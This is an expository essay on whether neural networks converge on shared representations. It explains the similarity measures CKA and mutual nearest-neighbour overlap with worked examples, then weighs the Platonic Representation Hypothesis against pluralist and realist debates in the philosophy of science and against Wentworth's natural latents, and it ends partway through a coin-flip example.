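# Do neural networks converge on the same representations? The evidence and the pluralist critique

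## How the representations of two networks are compared

An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the data. The network computes a series of long lists of numbers between input and output, and researchers call each list a representation of the input. Researchers who compare these lists often find that networks with different designs, training data and tasks arrange the same inputs in similar ways.

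Researchers disagree about why the representations of different networks match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that larger and more capable networks come closer to it. Critics who draw on the philosophy of scientific practice reply that people make a representation for some purpose and for some part of the world, so a match between two networks shows how far their data, tasks and training methods overlap. Both sides use the same kind of measurement, and much of their disagreement is about what it can show.

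In the simplest comparison, researchers take two networks trained separately by different teams and run the same photographs, say a thousand, through both. They then check whether the photographs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other.

### From activations to a kernel

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, and each number in the output is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces, usually at one chosen layer. People also call this vector an embedding, especially when they think of it as the input's position in a space. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty ways to compare networks. It stacks the vectors for all the test inputs into a table with one row per input and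 one column per neuron.

Two networks can be compared even if they take different kinds of input. With captioned images, for example, a vision model processes the image, a language model processes its caption, and the two resulting vectors are treated as a pair. A language model produces a vector for each word fragment, so researchers must choose how to combine these into one vector for the whole caption. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) averaged them. For images, they used the vector at a position that vision models reserve for a summary of the picture. They then scored every layer of one network against every layer of the other and kept the highest score, as Huh and colleagues had done.

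The paired vectors cannot be compared number by number. Their lengths can differ, and the networks in the study by Gröger and colleagues ranged in width from about 200 to about 8,000 numbers per input. Even when the widths are equal, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so the tenth neuron of one network has no reason to correspond to the tenth neuron of another. Rotating a representation can also change every coordinate while preserving the distances between inputs. For example, if one photograph is at the point (3, 0) of a plane and another is at (0, 4), they are 5 units apart. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 3) and (−4, 0), which are also 5 units apart.

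Researchers have to decide which changes of coordinates to ignore when they compare representations. Raghu and colleagues made an early proposal in 2017, which was to ignore any reversible linear transformation, including those that stretch some directions and squeeze others, because the next layer of the network could undo it. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, such transformations can generally turn any arrangement of the inputs into any other. A measure that ignores them therefore gives all these arrangements the same score. Kornblith and colleagues proposed ignoring only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. The two measures at the centre of the convergence debate both follow this rule, though it doesn't suit every case. Klabunde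 and colleagues mention word embeddings whose axes have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", and a rotation would remove those meanings.

The kernel puts the rule into practice. For a network $f$ and inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ it is the table of similarities

$$K_{ij} = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle ,$$

where the brackets stand for the inner product: multiply the matching coordinates of the two vectors and add up the results. A rotation leaves every entry as it was. And a network with 200 neurons and a network with 8,000, given the same thousand photographs, both yield a table of a thousand rows and a thousand columns, which makes comparison possible. If one first rescales every vector to length one, a larger inner product always means a smaller distance, so the kernel also records which inputs are near which.

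Comparing networks by their kernels discards information about individual neurons, so two networks can have identical kernels even when no neuron in one behaves like any neuron in the other.

### Comparing neighbours and comparing whole tables

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, takes each input in turn, lists its $k$ closest companions in network A and in network B, and counts how many names appear on both lists. Write $N_A(i)$ for the list of input $i$ in network A. Then

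$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

A score of 1 means that every input has the same $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks. The measure is local, and it does not depend on the order of those neighbours, their distances from the input, or anything beyond the $k$-th neighbour.

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two tables as wholes. One first centers each kernel, by subtracting from every entry the average of its row and the average of its column and adding back the average of the whole table. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the centered kernels of the two networks,

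$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}} .$$

The CKA score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when one centered table is a multiple of the other. CKA is a global measure because the sum includes every pair of inputs, close or distant.

Kornblith and colleagues supported CKA with a test. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting points and, for each layer of one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 percent of the time. Canonical correlation analysis, an older technique that disregards every reversible linear transformation, did so 1.4 or 10.6 percent of the time, depending on how one averages its results. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers,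 the design behind today's language models, so the contrast is partly due to the choice of classifier. The test shows that CKA can rank layers correctly when the ranking is known in advance, but it doesn't establish what a particular score, such as 0.6, means.

CKA also gives more weight to directions along which the inputs vary more, so broad contrasts dominate the result. Kornblith and colleagues found that, in the second-to-last layer of those classifiers, two networks shared only about ten dimensions, and they had ten classes to tell apart. Two networks can therefore have a high CKA and still differ a lot in how they represent finer distinctions.

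Huh and colleagues started with CKA and found only "a very weak trend" toward similarity, even among models of the same kind. They switched to neighbour overlap because they considered CKA too strict. It takes into account, for example, exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, which may not be worth measuring. Their reason is sensible, although they gave it after CKA had shown little. To their credit, they also published the results for the other measures.

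### Five items on a line

As a simple example of how both measures behave, suppose two models place five items on a line, so that each item's representation is a single number.

| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| wolf | 1 | 4 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 of 2 |
| cat | 3 | 1 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
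| car | 10 | 11 | truck, cat | truck, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| truck | 12 | 10 | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 of 2 |

With $k=2$ the overlap is the average of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which is 0.8. Unrelated models would also overlap by chance. If we shuffle model B's items at random, each neighbour on A's list has $k$ chances in $n-1$ of being on B's list, so the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$, a result that Gröger and colleagues prove in general. Here it is 2/4, or 0.5. Of the 120 ways to shuffle five items, 16 give an overlap of 0.8 or more, so this score alone is weak evidence that the models are similar.

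The choice of $k$ matters just as much:

| k | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

At $k=1$, only the car and the truck keep their nearest neighbour. The dog's nearest neighbour, for example, is the wolf in A and the cat in B. At $k=2$, each animal's list includes all the other animals, so the score no longer reflects which one is closest. At $k=3$, the score is again 0.8, but this is almost uninformative because chance alone would give 0.75. Both models separate animals from vehicles but differ within the animals, and no single row of the table shows both facts.

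For items on a line, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two sets of positions. Here it is 0.85, compared with an average of 0.25 under shuffling. If the car and the truck in model A are moved much further out, to 100 and 102, every neighbour list stays the same, so mKNN doesn't change. CKA rises to 0.91 because the gap between animals and vehicles now outweighs all other differences, even though the models still disagree about the wolf. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that stretching distances while keeping their order leaves all neighbours intact but can also lower CKA. For example, the stretched version of model A has a neighbour overlap of 1 with the original but a CKA of 0.95.

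The choice of items changes the result most. When the two vehicles are dropped and the models are compared on the animals alone, the overlap at $k=1$ is 0, where chance would give 0.5, and CKA falls from 0.85 to less than 0.01, though neither model has changed. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) argues that this is normal, and that the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of measure. It also notes that different measures disagree on the same data, and that there is no outside standard for a good similarity score.

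The highest overlap that Huh and colleagues report between a language model and a vision model is 0.16, with $k=10$ and roughly a thousand captioned images. On average, an image and its caption share 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 for any one pair of layers, so the score is far above chance but far below 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong similarity with some noise or weak similarity with major differences left to explain. The 0.01 baseline is also somewhat too low, because picking the best pair of layers raises the chance level. For CKA, the width of the networks raises it too. Gröger and colleagues therefore calibrate each score against the scores from shuffled pairings.

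The score also depends on the size of the test set. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 percent of a thousand images, but the nearest 0.01 percent of a hundred thousand. Shi and colleagues stress that a larger test set with the same $k$ compares the two networks at a finer scale, so a lower score there need not contradict a higher score on the smaller set.

### Four claims that a similarity score might support

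Discussions of convergence move quickly from a score to conclusions of quite different reach. There are at least four of them:

1. Similarity now: two particular networks arrange particular inputs alike, to a degree that chance does not explain.
2. Convergence with scale: similarity rises as networks grow or improve.
3. A common cause in the world: similarity rises because the networks are all fitting the same reality, and would rise even if their data and training methods had less in common.
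4. Sameness of what is represented: the matching vectors stand for the same things.

Convergence with scale means that similarity increases as networks grow, so networks can be similar without converging. Two small networks might share eight of ten neighbours, and if their larger successors also share eight of ten, similarity is high but has not increased. A rise in the score from 0.05 to 0.16 would be convergence, though at a low level of similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) warns that an increase in one score does not imply convergence in every aspect of the geometry, and the five items show how a score can rise without it.

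The claim about a common cause needs other evidence, because a similarity score doesn't show why two networks match. Two networks trained on the same web pages might match because the pages describe the same world, or only because both networks learned from the same text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to vary the data and the training and check whether the similarity remains.

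Two networks can have matching kernels and still represent different things. Imagine that a thermometer and a pressure gauge are fixed to a sealed tank of gas and both are read on a hundred different days. Pressure in the tank rises linearly with temperature, so the two sets of readings have the same neighbours and a CKA of 1, even though one instrument measures temperature and the other measures pressure. If some gas were let out between readings, the two sets would no longer match. Networks also differ in what their later layers do with a representation. Klabunde and colleagues note that seemingly similar representations can lead to different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from different representations.

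Two positions in the philosophy of science bear on how much of this list to accept. Scientific realism holds that successful science describes, at least approximately, a world that exists independently of us. Huh and colleagues relate their hypothesis to convergent realism, a version of this view which holds that science is converging on the truth. On that reading, networks are like independent investigators whose results converge because they study the same thing.

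Practice-based pluralism holds that several scientific representations of the same subject can be legitimate at once, because each suits the aims, instruments and methods of a particular practice. An engineer modeling the flow in a pipe treats water as a continuous fluid, while a chemist treats it as molecules, and on this view neither representation has to replace the other. A pluralist can accept every score and upward trend and still ask over which inputs, and for which tasks, the networks came to match. In the example with five items, CKA is either 0.85 or almost zero, depending on the answer.

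## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and the case for convergence

Defenders of convergence expect the choice of data and tasks to matter less as networks improve. Huh and colleagues assume that there is a single real world and that images, sentences and sounds are different projections of it. For example, a photograph and a written description can be projections of the same beach. On this view, a network trained on photographs and one trained on text learn from the same source. Huh and colleagues expect both to come closer to one model of that source as the networks get larger and train on more varied data and tasks.

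The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall and take them for the whole of reality. The training data correspond to the shadows, and Huh and colleagues expect networks to recover the joint distribution of events, meaning how probable each combination of events is. A network with such a model would represent that waves tend to occur with sand and not with skis, but it need not represent what waves are made of.

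Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, take the reference to Plato more literally. They accept that networks share structure but reject the claim, which they attribute to Huh and colleagues, that this structure represents reality at its most fundamental level. They also point out that networks' representations could become more similar without becoming more accurate. That distinction matters, but the mathematics of Huh and colleagues does not require a fundamental level of reality. An "event" can be any variable that indexes observations, even one with no physical meaning. Their experiments also address the statistical claim, not the metaphysical one.

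### Strong networks resemble one another

The hypothesis builds on what Bansal and colleagues, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks have roughly the same internal representations, even if their starting points, designs, data and objectives differ. The name refers to the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike, while every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. In the alternative "snowflakes" scenario, a vast number of networks perform well but differ widely inside. If the Anna Karenina scenario is right, engineers should be able to use model stitching, which plugs part of one network into another, to combine successful networks with little loss of performance.

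Huh and colleagues also claim that the representation successful networks share reflects the statistics of the world. Networks could share a representation without this being true, for example if they were alike only because they had learned from the same data.

To test whether strong networks are alike, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers of various sizes, trained in several ways, such as classifying images, filling in hidden patches or matching images to captions. Another sixty were ResNets, an older design, trained by contrastive learning, which gives related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones. The last was an untrained ResNet with random weights.

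Huh and colleagues measured competence with 19 image-classification tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. For each task, they left the network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its representations, with at most 10,000 examples. A network counted as solving a task if it scored at least 80 percent of the best performance among the 78 networks. They grouped the networks by how many tasks they had solved and computed the average neighbour overlap within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs of places, none of them from the benchmark.

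Networks that solved more tasks had much more similar representations than those that solved few, as the Anna Karenina scenario predicts. The choice of similarity measure made little difference here, since most of the alternatives Huh and colleagues tried ranked the pairs of vision models similarly.

However, the design confounds competence with training data. Many of the ResNets were trained on synthetic images, and the synthetic datasets differed between networks. These networks probably make up much of the weak end of the scale, and they would differ from one another even if competence had no effect of its own. A cleaner test would vary competence while holding the data fixed, then vary the data while holding competence fixed.

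### Images against captions

Any similarity between vision and language models is harder to explain by shared data, because one network receives only pixels and the other only text. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia to compare three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with five kinds of vision transformer. They scored each language model by how well it predicted a separate sample of web text, about four million word fragments long.

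The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbourhoods matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. In a further comparison that included newer language models, those more similar to the vision model DINOv2 tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But larger language models do better on most tests, so this correlation does not show that similarity to a vision model contributes to the results.

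Some details of the method affected the result. Averaging a language model's vectors over the whole caption gave a clear signal, while using only the last vector did not. Huh and colleagues also varied the number of neighbours in a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours. The rise in similarity was clear with few neighbours but became inconclusive as the number approached the whole table. Shi and colleagues object that the hypothesis claims full agreement between representations while its evidence concerns only neighbours. Researchers still dispute whether any global trend survives correction for chance.

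Among the vision models, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, matched language models best. Further training to classify images weakened the match, so training on a narrower task moved the network away from the supposed common representation. This result is consistent with Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, which predicts convergence only for networks that serve many tasks, but it shows that the similarity is not a fixed property of capable networks.

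All these results date from 2024, when the highest score between a vision and a language model was 0.16 out of a possible 1. Newer models have not closed the gap. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, tested later language models against a mid-sized DINOv2 vision model on the same benchmark. Qwen2.5 scored 0.125 with 3 billion parameters, 0.118 with 7 billion and 0.154 with 72 billion. These scores are only roughly comparable with the 2024 ones, because the vision models may differ in size. Among the Qwen2.5 models, a 24-fold increase in parameters raised the score by about 0.03, which means the language and vision models shared, on average, less than a third of one additional neighbour out of ten.

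Other evidence indicates that the match across modalities goes beyond a few neighbours. If two kernels agree, it should be possible to match pictures to words from the two tables alone, without any captioned examples. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues did this for the ten classes of a standard image collection and classified 51.1 percent of the images correctly, where guessing would give 10 percent. Earlier researchers had matched words across languages in a similar way. The procedure could not work if the geometries of the two networks were unrelated, but an accuracy of about half shows that the match is far from exact.

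### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence: the tasks a network has to solve, the range of functions it can express, and the training process's bias toward some solutions over others.

The first cause is that each new task or training example adds a constraint, which shrinks the set of adequate representations. A network that only has to tell day from night could represent only the brightness of each picture. If it must also tell beaches from snowfields, brightness is no longer enough, and if it must count people as well, most of the representations that handled the first two tasks will fail. Huh and colleagues call this idea the multitask scaling hypothesis. They argue that even a single training objective can impose many tasks, since predicting the next word may require grammar in one sentence and arithmetic in another.

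Narrowing the solutions available to two networks does not necessarily leave them with the same ones. If one network learns a thousand tasks about proteins and another learns a thousand about driving, each has few solutions left, but the two sets may have little in common. The argument therefore holds only if the networks' tasks overlap or each collection of tasks is broad enough to determine the same structure. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that systems for predicting protein structure and for following road lanes may share little, and that a narrow task may reward shortcuts or even representations "detached from reality".

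The second cause is capacity. Suppose there is one best representation for a given objective. A small network may be unable to express it and will learn the best approximation it can, and two small networks of different design will usually learn different approximations. A larger network can express more functions, so it is more likely to reach the optimum or come close, and two large networks that are both close to the optimum must also be close to each other. The argument is sound if such an optimum exists and the networks' objectives share it. If their objectives have different optima, extra capacity lets each network get closer to its own, and their representations could even become less similar.

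The third cause Huh and colleagues propose is that training favours simple fits. Without this bias, greater capacity, the second cause, might produce more variety, because a network with billions of parameters can fit the same data in many ways, some of them needlessly complicated. Developers encourage simplicity directly, for example by penalizing large weights, but networks also tend towards simple fits without any penalty. If this tendency grows stronger with size, as Huh and colleagues suppose, larger networks will arrive at a smaller set of solutions.

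Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, describe a case where the training process selects a shared solution. They study embedded deep linear networks, a simplified model in which each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers. They prove that two such networks with different widths, depths and training data learn the same representation in every pair of layers, up to a rotation. This happens when the networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which makes a small correction after each small random sample of data. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible error do not match in this way, so low error alone can't explain the result.

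The proof shows that independent training can produce agreement even when the data differ, as the convergence view requires. But the agreement in the proof depends on the training method, so the proof gives less support to the claim that networks agree because they describe the same reality. The proof also concerns linear networks, while real networks are nonlinear, and Ziyin and Chuang note that it suggests at least six ways the agreement can break.

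### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

The three causes don't show what the common representation would look like. Huh and colleagues derive one candidate for contrastive learners in an idealized world.

Imagine a world made up of a long sequence of events of four kinds: waves, sand, snow and skis. Two events co-occur if they happen within a short time of each other. Suppose we collect 320 co-occurring pairs and count how many there are of each kind.

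| | waves | sand | snow | skis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waves | 40 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| sand | 30 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| snow | 5 | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| skis | 5 | 5 | 30 | 40 |

Each row adds up to 80, so each kind of event accounts for a quarter of the total. If events paired up at random, every cell would therefore contain 320 × ¼ × ¼ = 20 pairs. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the actual frequency of a pair with this chance level:

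$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} .$$

Using base-2 logarithms (the base only changes the scale), the PMI is log(30/20), or about 0.58, for waves and sand, log(5/20), or −2, for waves and snow, and log(40/20), or 1, for waves and another occurrence of waves. PMI is positive when two events occur together more often than chance would suggest, and negative when they occur together less often.

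A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations instead of this table, and learns to judge whether each pair is positive (the two occurred close together) or negative (the two were drawn independently). In 320 pairs of each type, waves and sand will appear together about 30 times among the positive pairs and 20 times among the negative ones. The best possible judgment is therefore odds of 30 to 20 that the pair is positive, and the logarithm of these odds is 0.58, the same as the PMI. This holds for every cell, because each combination appears among the negative pairs at the chance rate that PMI divides by.

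The ratio of positive to negative pairs adds the same constant to the logarithm of the odds for every combination of events. With four positive pairs for every negative pair, all the odds are four times higher than with equal numbers, so every base-2 logarithm rises by 2.

Huh and colleagues then assume that the learner computes its judgment as the inner product of two representations. If training succeeds completely, then for any two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$

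$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)+c ,$$

where $c$ is the constant. The left side is an entry of the network's kernel, so the kernel is the PMI table with a constant added.

Whether suitable representations exist also depends on the constant. The sixteen PMI values in the example sum to about −9.7. All the entries in a table of inner products sum to the squared length of the sum of the vectors, which can't be negative, so no set of vectors can reproduce the PMI table without the constant. With $c=2$, one solution is (1.73, 0, 0, 0) for waves, (1.49, 0.88, 0, 0) for sand, (0, 0, 1.73, 0) for snow and (0, 0, 1.49, 0.88) for skis. The inner product of waves and sand is then 2.58, and that of waves and snow is 0. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists whenever the co-occurrences are smooth enough, in a sense they define.

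To extend the result from observations to Z, Huh and colleagues assume that the map between events and observations is bijective, meaning that each event produces exactly one observation and each observation comes from exactly one event. If there is one photograph for each kind of event, the table for photographs has the same counts as the table for events, with pictures in place of the labels. The same is true of a table for words. A learner that receives only photographs and a learner that receives only words will therefore independently arrive at the same PMI values, and at the same kernel up to a constant. This shared kernel represents Z in the sense that it records how the events co-occur.

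As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues looked at colours. They sampled 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels from small photographs and used the PMI between their colours to arrange the colours in three dimensions. They also arranged 20 colour words by their distances in two language models. Both methods gave roughly the layout that psychologists use for perceived colour, in which orange lies between red and yellow. The agreement is striking because the pixels and the words come from such different sources. However, colour is a favourable case because it has few dimensions, and Huh and colleagues rotated and rescaled each layout to fit the perceptual one before comparing them by eye.

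The derivation also covers only learners with a contrastive objective, while language models predict the next word fragment. It concerns only pairs of events, and Huh and colleagues present its result as one candidate among others. It also assumes that photographs and sentences sample the same events equally often. In practice, photographers and writers choose different subjects, so their tables would differ even if every observation revealed its event perfectly.

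Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) support the hypothesis, but say in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that there is still no consensus on what networks converge to. They propose that it is the set of attributes each object has, such as being an animal or being red. They attribute part of the remaining difference between networks to a lack of data, and report that the representations of language models and text-embedding models are more alike for common English words than for rare ones. Their explanation is that more examples give a more precise estimate. This fits the expectation that more data will bring networks closer together, at least where the networks are estimating the same thing.

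### When an observation loses information

The one-to-one assumption carries most of the weight in the step from observations to Z. To see what happens without it, suppose that the camera in the example overexposes its pictures, so that sand and snow both appear as the same white ground. The learner that receives photographs now has only three kinds of observation:

| | waves | white ground | skis |
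|---|---|---|---|
| waves | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| white ground | 35 | 90 | 35 |
| skis | 5 | 35 | 40 |

White ground now makes up half of all observations, so it would appear with waves 40 times by chance. They actually appear together 35 times, which gives a PMI of −0.19. White ground and skis have the same PMI. A learner that receives words still has the original table, where waves have a PMI of 0.58 with sand and −2 with snow, so the two kernels no longer match. A larger network or more photographs will not make them match, because the photographs do not contain the distinction between sand and snow.

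The damage depends on which events the observations merge. Suppose that the camera separates sand from snow but the writers use the single word "winter" for both snow and skis. The PMI between waves and sand is still 0.58, and the PMI between waves and winter is −2, the same as it was for waves with snow and with skis. The text learner loses only the difference between snow and skis, and the rest of its kernel matches the original. Representations can therefore lose information and still agree at a coarser level, provided that the merged events relate to everything else in the same way. Research on natural latents, which are summary variables that one can recover from different parts of a system, examines when such a coarser level exists.

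Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks with fundamentally different information cannot reach the same representation. They ask, for example, whether language can convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, or whether an image can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker hypothesis, that the information two kinds of input share limits how similar their representations can be. As a first test, they had a language model summarize detailed image descriptions at several lengths. Longer summaries produced representations more similar to those of the vision models, as the weaker hypothesis predicts. But longer texts may also be easier for language models to represent for other reasons, so the test doesn't establish that the added information caused the increase.

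Fiction raises a different difficulty. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and that pictures of dragons lie near pictures of serpents and monsters. No dragon caused any of these observations. A defender of the hypothesis could count stories and drawings among the events of Z, since people do tell stories in which dragons resemble serpents. That reply works, but it changes what convergence would show, because the shared model would then describe human culture as well as the world that culture is about.

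Balestriero and LeCun give the strongest recent answer to the problem of lost and added information. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which learn by giving similar representations to two views of the same thing, with an extra term that prevents all representations from becoming identical. They first prove a result much like the one above. Separately trained JEPAs learn the same representation up to a rotation if different states of the world look different in every modality, the pairs of views connect the same states in each modality, and the best solution is unique up to rotation. This is again because the training problem is the same in each modality except for its labels. When the pairs connect partly different states, the theory limits how much the representations can differ.

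They then allow each observation to include details that the other modality cannot reveal, such as the wording of a caption or the viewpoint of a photograph. How much of this detail a network retains depends on its training pairs. Two people who describe the same photograph will choose different words, so a network trained on such pairs learns to ignore the wording. Two partly masked copies of a single caption share their wording, so a network trained on those can use it to recognize the pair. Any part of the representation that encodes wording does not help match an image.

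Balestriero and LeCun trained text networks on captions of 29,000 photographs and compared each with a separately trained image network. On 1,000 new photographs, the neighbour overlap was 0.062 for the network trained on different captions of the same photograph, 0.047 for the one trained on masked copies and 0.042 for the one trained to predict the next word fragment, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. Across the five captions of a photograph, the scene accounted for about 80 percent of the first network's representation, 66 percent of the second's and 61 percent of the third's. The theory predicts this order.

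On a much larger scale, a text network with 109 million parameters reached an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the benchmark of Huh and colleagues, more than Qwen2.5 did with 72 billion parameters. The network trained on three descriptions of each of 940 million web images. It never received an image, but an image-captioning model wrote two of the three descriptions, and grouping the descriptions by image indicates which sentences concern the same scene. The grouping alone doesn't explain the advantage, at least in the smaller experiment. When Balestriero and LeCun gave a next-word model pairs of captions from the same photograph, its overlap rose only from 0.042 to 0.043.

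These results strengthen one part of the convergence view and weaken another. Networks can come to agree without access to each other's kind of data, and a theorem now gives the conditions for this. But the agreement depends on which pairs of observations the developers choose to treat as equivalent, and a good choice increased agreement more than making the network several hundred times larger. Huh and colleagues had expected scale to be sufficient, though not necessarily efficient.

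### Convergent realism and its critics

The philosophical model for the hypothesis is convergent realism. *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (Laudan, 1981) set out to refute a version in which theories in mature sciences are typically approximately true, and later theories are closer to the truth than earlier ones. Realists argue that the accuracy of these theories' predictions would be a miracle if the theories were not close to the truth. Huh and colleagues argue similarly that, if networks are converging on a more accurate representation of reality, similarity should go together with better performance.

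Laudan replied that many successful theories in the history of science have central terms that refer to nothing. His main example is the ether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists used to explain the behaviour of light. Fresnel's version of the theory led to the surprising prediction that the shadow of a circular disc has a bright spot at its centre, and experiments confirmed it, even though there is no ether. Laudan also listed the phlogiston theory of combustion and the caloric theory of heat, and he guessed that for every successful theory that refers to real things, about six did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* objects that this ratio is hard to assess, because it depends on how one counts theories and judges their success. But the ether alone is enough to show that success does not guarantee truth. By analogy, networks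 could perform well and agree with one another while their shared representation misdescribes its subject.

Realists usually answer by dividing a theory into parts. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it, and that later theories tend to keep those parts. In *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, Psillos replies that changes of theory were less radical than Laudan suggests and that a fairly stable network of theoretical claims has emerged from them. Henri Poincaré defended a more modest version around 1900. He observed that Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which interprets them differently. On this view, science retains knowledge of the relations between things, while the things themselves remain unknown.

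Poincaré's version fits the Platonic Representation Hypothesis best, because a kernel also records only relations. It doesn't specify what the vectors stand for, as with the thermometer and the pressure gauge. Laudan's examples are a weaker objection to a realist about networks who claims only that the relations are right.

Kyle Stanford objects to the reply by division. He argues that realists use present theories to decide both which parts of a past theory were true and which parts produced its success, so it is no surprise that the two coincide. Psillos answers that historians can identify the sources of a theory's success without looking at what replaced it. He accepts that continuity alone does not establish truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his strategy, realists must first show that theories converge and then argue that truth best explains the convergence.

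The case for networks needs the same two steps. The experiments of Huh and colleagues address the first. For the second, they would have to show that a common reality explains the similarity better than rival explanations do, and they name some of those rivals themselves. Researchers often want AI systems to reason and perform as people do, which could push networks toward human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs that suit the available computer chips also tend to succeed, whatever their other merits. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks and brains may be similar because they have similar tasks and data, which a pluralist could accept.

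Huh and colleagues also concede that convergence has not appeared everywhere. Robotics has no standard way to represent the state of the world comparable to those for images and text. They expect other fields to follow vision and language eventually, and attribute the delay in robotics partly to expensive, slow hardware, which limits the amount and variety of training data.

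## The natural abstraction argument and the dispute over coarse-graining

The claim that networks match because they share a world requires an account of how the world could lead different learners to the same representation. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed one that doesn't depend on how neural networks work. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world has summaries that are far smaller than the full details, and that a wide variety of learners will come to use them because they are good for prediction. For example, a wooden chair contains trillions of trillions of atoms, but anyone who knows its shape, position and orientation can say roughly where they all are.

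Wentworth, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, treats an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of a system that is relevant far away from it. For example, the tilt of a chair leg affects the other end of the chair, but the jitter of one atom in the leg does not.

The hypothesis combines a theorem with a claim about the world. The theorem gives conditions under which one learner's summary can always be recovered from another's. The claim is that the world often meets those conditions, and most of the dispute is about this claim.

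### Mediation and redundancy

A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider a system with two observable parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. They call a latent $\Lambda$ natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation requires that the parts are independent once one knows the latent:

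$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

Redundancy requires that each part is enough to work out the latent:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

Real systems rarely meet either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow small errors. For redundancy, they require only that $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\varepsilon$ for each part. Here $H(\Lambda\mid X_i)$ is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the latent $\Lambda$ after observing the part $X_i$. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty.

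Their essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates the conditions with two drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines. Bob copies only the green ones and adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent, because they appear in both drawings and nothing else connects the two. Alice's whole drawing would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because nobody could reconstruct it from Bob's. A single green line would satisfy redundancy but not mediation, because the drawings would still share the other green lines.

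### A thousand flips of a coin

Suppose we flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips and the last 500 as the two parts. If we know that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, we expect 300 heads in the second half, whatever happened in the first. If we don't know the bias and consider every value equally likely, we expect 250 at first, but after seeing 310 heads in the first half, we expect about 310 in the second. The first half helps us predict the second only because it tells us about the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation.

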